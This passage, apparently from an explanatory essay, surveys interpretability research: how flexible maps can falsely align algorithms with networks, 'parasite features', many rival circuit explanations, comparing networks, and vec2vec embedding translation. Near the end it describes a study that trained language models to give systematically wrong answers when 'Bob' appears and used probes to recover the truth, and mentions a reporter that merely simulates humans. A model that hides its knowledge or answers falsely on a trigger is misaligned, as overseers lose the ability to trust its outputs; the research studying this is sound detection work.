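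For the two algorithms that compare pairs, the linear map's score fell substantially in the third layer, while the nonlinear map's score was nearly perfect in all three layers. The most complex maps also scored over 80% on an untrained network with random connection strengths. A third algorithm, which starts by copying the first item, scored about 50% with every kind of map. Its nonlinear map could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly but not 1,280,000, so it probably lacked the capacity the theorem requires.

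Sutter and colleagues then tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Ann and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to", where the answer is "Ann". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was the first or the second person named. Nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm with untrained models of every size with 100% accuracy. They also aligned it, less accurately, with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task.

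The test sentences were new, but their names had also appeared in training. When Sutter and colleagues tested with different names, the map for the untrained 410-million-parameter model failed. On the trained model, the nonlinear map was still perfect and the linear one did reasonably well. A harder test of generalisation therefore revealed the false success without limiting the map's complexity, though the researchers had to guess which feature the map relied on.

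### When the right algorithm is known

In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues chose in advance the steps that each network should follow. Let P, Q and R record whether each of three pairs matches. The formulas "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" and "Q and (P or R)" always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps. The researchers trained one network to follow the first formula's steps and another to follow the second's.

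| Algorithm built into the network | Linear map's score for that algorithm | Linear map's score for the rival | With nonlinear maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| (P and Q) or (Q and R) | Nearly perfect | About 75% | The gap almost disappears |
| Q and (P or R) | Nearly perfect | About 65% | The gap disappears |

This is the best evidence here that a simple map can pick out the intended algorithm when a flexible one can't. But training had placed each intermediate step in particular neurons, so a linear map was bound to work for these networks. Sutter and colleagues discuss evidence that some networks encode concepts nonlinearly, and a rule that allowed only linear maps would miss those concepts.

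Linear maps can also find connections that a network doesn't make. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a language model with one extra neuron that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman. No other part of the model uses this neuron's output. Another number in the hidden state controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

Suppose the extra neuron holds −2 for a man and 2 for a woman, and the verb is singular when the other number is −1 and plural when it is 1. The pair is then (−2, −1) for "The man next to the counter" and (2, −1) for "The woman next to the counter". A linear map can define a new variable along the diagonal, where both numbers increase equally. If we replace its value for the man with its value for the woman, both numbers rise by 2 and the pair becomes (0, 1). The verb changes from "is" to "are", as if the model made verbs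 agree with gender.

The experiments found such "parasite features" in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. A designer who relied only on the score might conclude that the network has a concept it never uses.

### Tens of thousands of explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations pass the usual tests in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 159 perfect alignments between this network and the two algorithms they tried. They also found 85 circuits, parts of the network that give the right output on their own. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each as logic gates, or 45,543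 in total.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

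Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity could not single out one explanation, and ask whether we should dismiss a rival for having one extra node. Under a strict length rule we would dismiss it, but a small change of description language could reverse that preference. Given a program that lists all 45,543 interpretations, an index of about 16 bits picks out any one of them, so most of their lengths can differ by only a few bits.

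More recent studies have found the same problem in language models.

- *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) varied the settings of the search and got many different circuits for a single task in GPT-2 small, which compares numbers.
- *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that an analyst could defend, and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable.
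- *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of models. Alternative explanations were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists partial remedies, such as requiring each variable to use a separate part of the system and changing several variables at once, but acknowledges that a complicated enough map can still pass with these remedies in place.

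### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Restricted maps do better when the question is whether two networks work in the same way. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) measure how well a linear map can turn one network's hidden states into another's. They first alter parts of each network that don't affect its behaviour, to see how much variation a single algorithm allows. If two networks differ by no more than that, they probably share an algorithm, and researchers can conclude this without identifying the algorithm.

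They tested this on six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. They used 100 networks for each algorithm. The similarity score, which runs from 0 to 1, averaged 0.43 among the different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The score also separated GPT-2 from Pythia models on the task about who receives the coin, where earlier researchers had found different circuits in the two families. It averaged 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

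### Translation without a dictionary

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two such models usually produce incompatible lists. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a method that translates between them without ever receiving the same text encoded by both models.

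The method trains on a million embeddings from each model, and the two sets come from different texts. Its translator converts embeddings from both models into a shared form, and from there into either model's embeddings. A second network learns to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, while the translator learns to produce embeddings that the second network classifies as real. The translator must also preserve the similarities between pairs of texts. Translating an embedding to the other model and back must leave it nearly unchanged, much as de Blanc's two maps should.

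Jha and colleagues tested a translation by translating one text's embedding, then ranking 8,192 texts, including the original, by how close their real embeddings were to the translated one. A random ranking would place the original text about 4,096th on average.

| Translation | Texts | Right text ranked first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | Questions and Wikipedia answers | 99% | 1.19 |
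| E5 to GTR | Questions and Wikipedia answers | 82% | 2.56 |
| E5 to GTR | Medical records | 1% | 1,030 |
| Granite to CLIP, trained partly on images | Questions and Wikipedia answers | 35% | 227 |
| GTE to CLIP | Questions and Wikipedia answers | 0% | 3,233 |

Across all 20 translations between the five text-only models, the right text ranked first at least 82% of the time on the kind of text used for training. This is strong evidence that the models arrange meanings in similar ways. It isn't evidence for preferring short translators, because the translator is a flexible neural network and nothing penalises its length. Preserving structure matters more, since accuracy from GTE to GTR fell from 91% to 0% when Jha and colleagues removed either the requirement about similarities or the one about round trips. The later *mini-vec2vec* (2025) uses linear transformations for the same task.

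Translated embeddings can be close to the correct ones on average and still fail to identify the right text. Translations from GTE to GTR and from CLIP to GTE both had an average similarity of 0.75 to the correct embeddings, but the right text ranked first 91% of the time for the first and almost never for the second. Training is also unreliable. With a fixed amount of training, 14 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy for closely related models, but only 3 of 15 did for unrelated ones. Measuring that accuracy requires the same texts embedded by both models, so a designer without such pairs would need another way to recognise the three successful runs.

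In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) study when translation is possible without parallel texts. They don't assume that the two collections of texts cover related subjects or have similar linguistic structure. For two simplified models of language, they prove bounds on the number of examples a translator needs and confirm them on artificial data. Their results suggest that people might be able to translate animal communication this way if it is complex enough.

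Complexity could help because most wrong translations of a rich language would produce nonsense, so more sentences would rule them out, just as more labels rule out a reporter's accidental fits. By contrast, if an animal used ten calls equally often and in any order, all 3.6 million ways of matching them to ten meanings would fit. Even in a rich language, more sentences might not rule out a translator that swapped "left" and "right" everywhere, because its sentences could all sound plausible.

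### Wrong outputs and missing labels

In the vault, the reporter has to answer correctly when the video misleads people. Finding the right answer inside a model whose output is wrong does not necessarily show that a probe can do this, because the probe may have computed the answer itself, as the flexible maps apparently did for the small Pythia models. Even the linear maps of Sutter and colleagues were sometimes more accurate than the network itself.

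Alex Mallen, Nora Belrose and colleagues tried a cleaner test in 2023. They trained language models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes usually still recovered the right answer, especially in the middle layers. This is encouraging, but people could check the answers, so a human simulator could have passed the test too.

None of these experiments can test a map for a concept that people can't label. If a predictor relied on a concept we had no word for and no examples of, we couldn't train an ordinary probe to find it or write an algorithm that used it as a variable. A method like vec2vec might carry the concept over to a second network, but only as another list of numbers that nobody could interpret.
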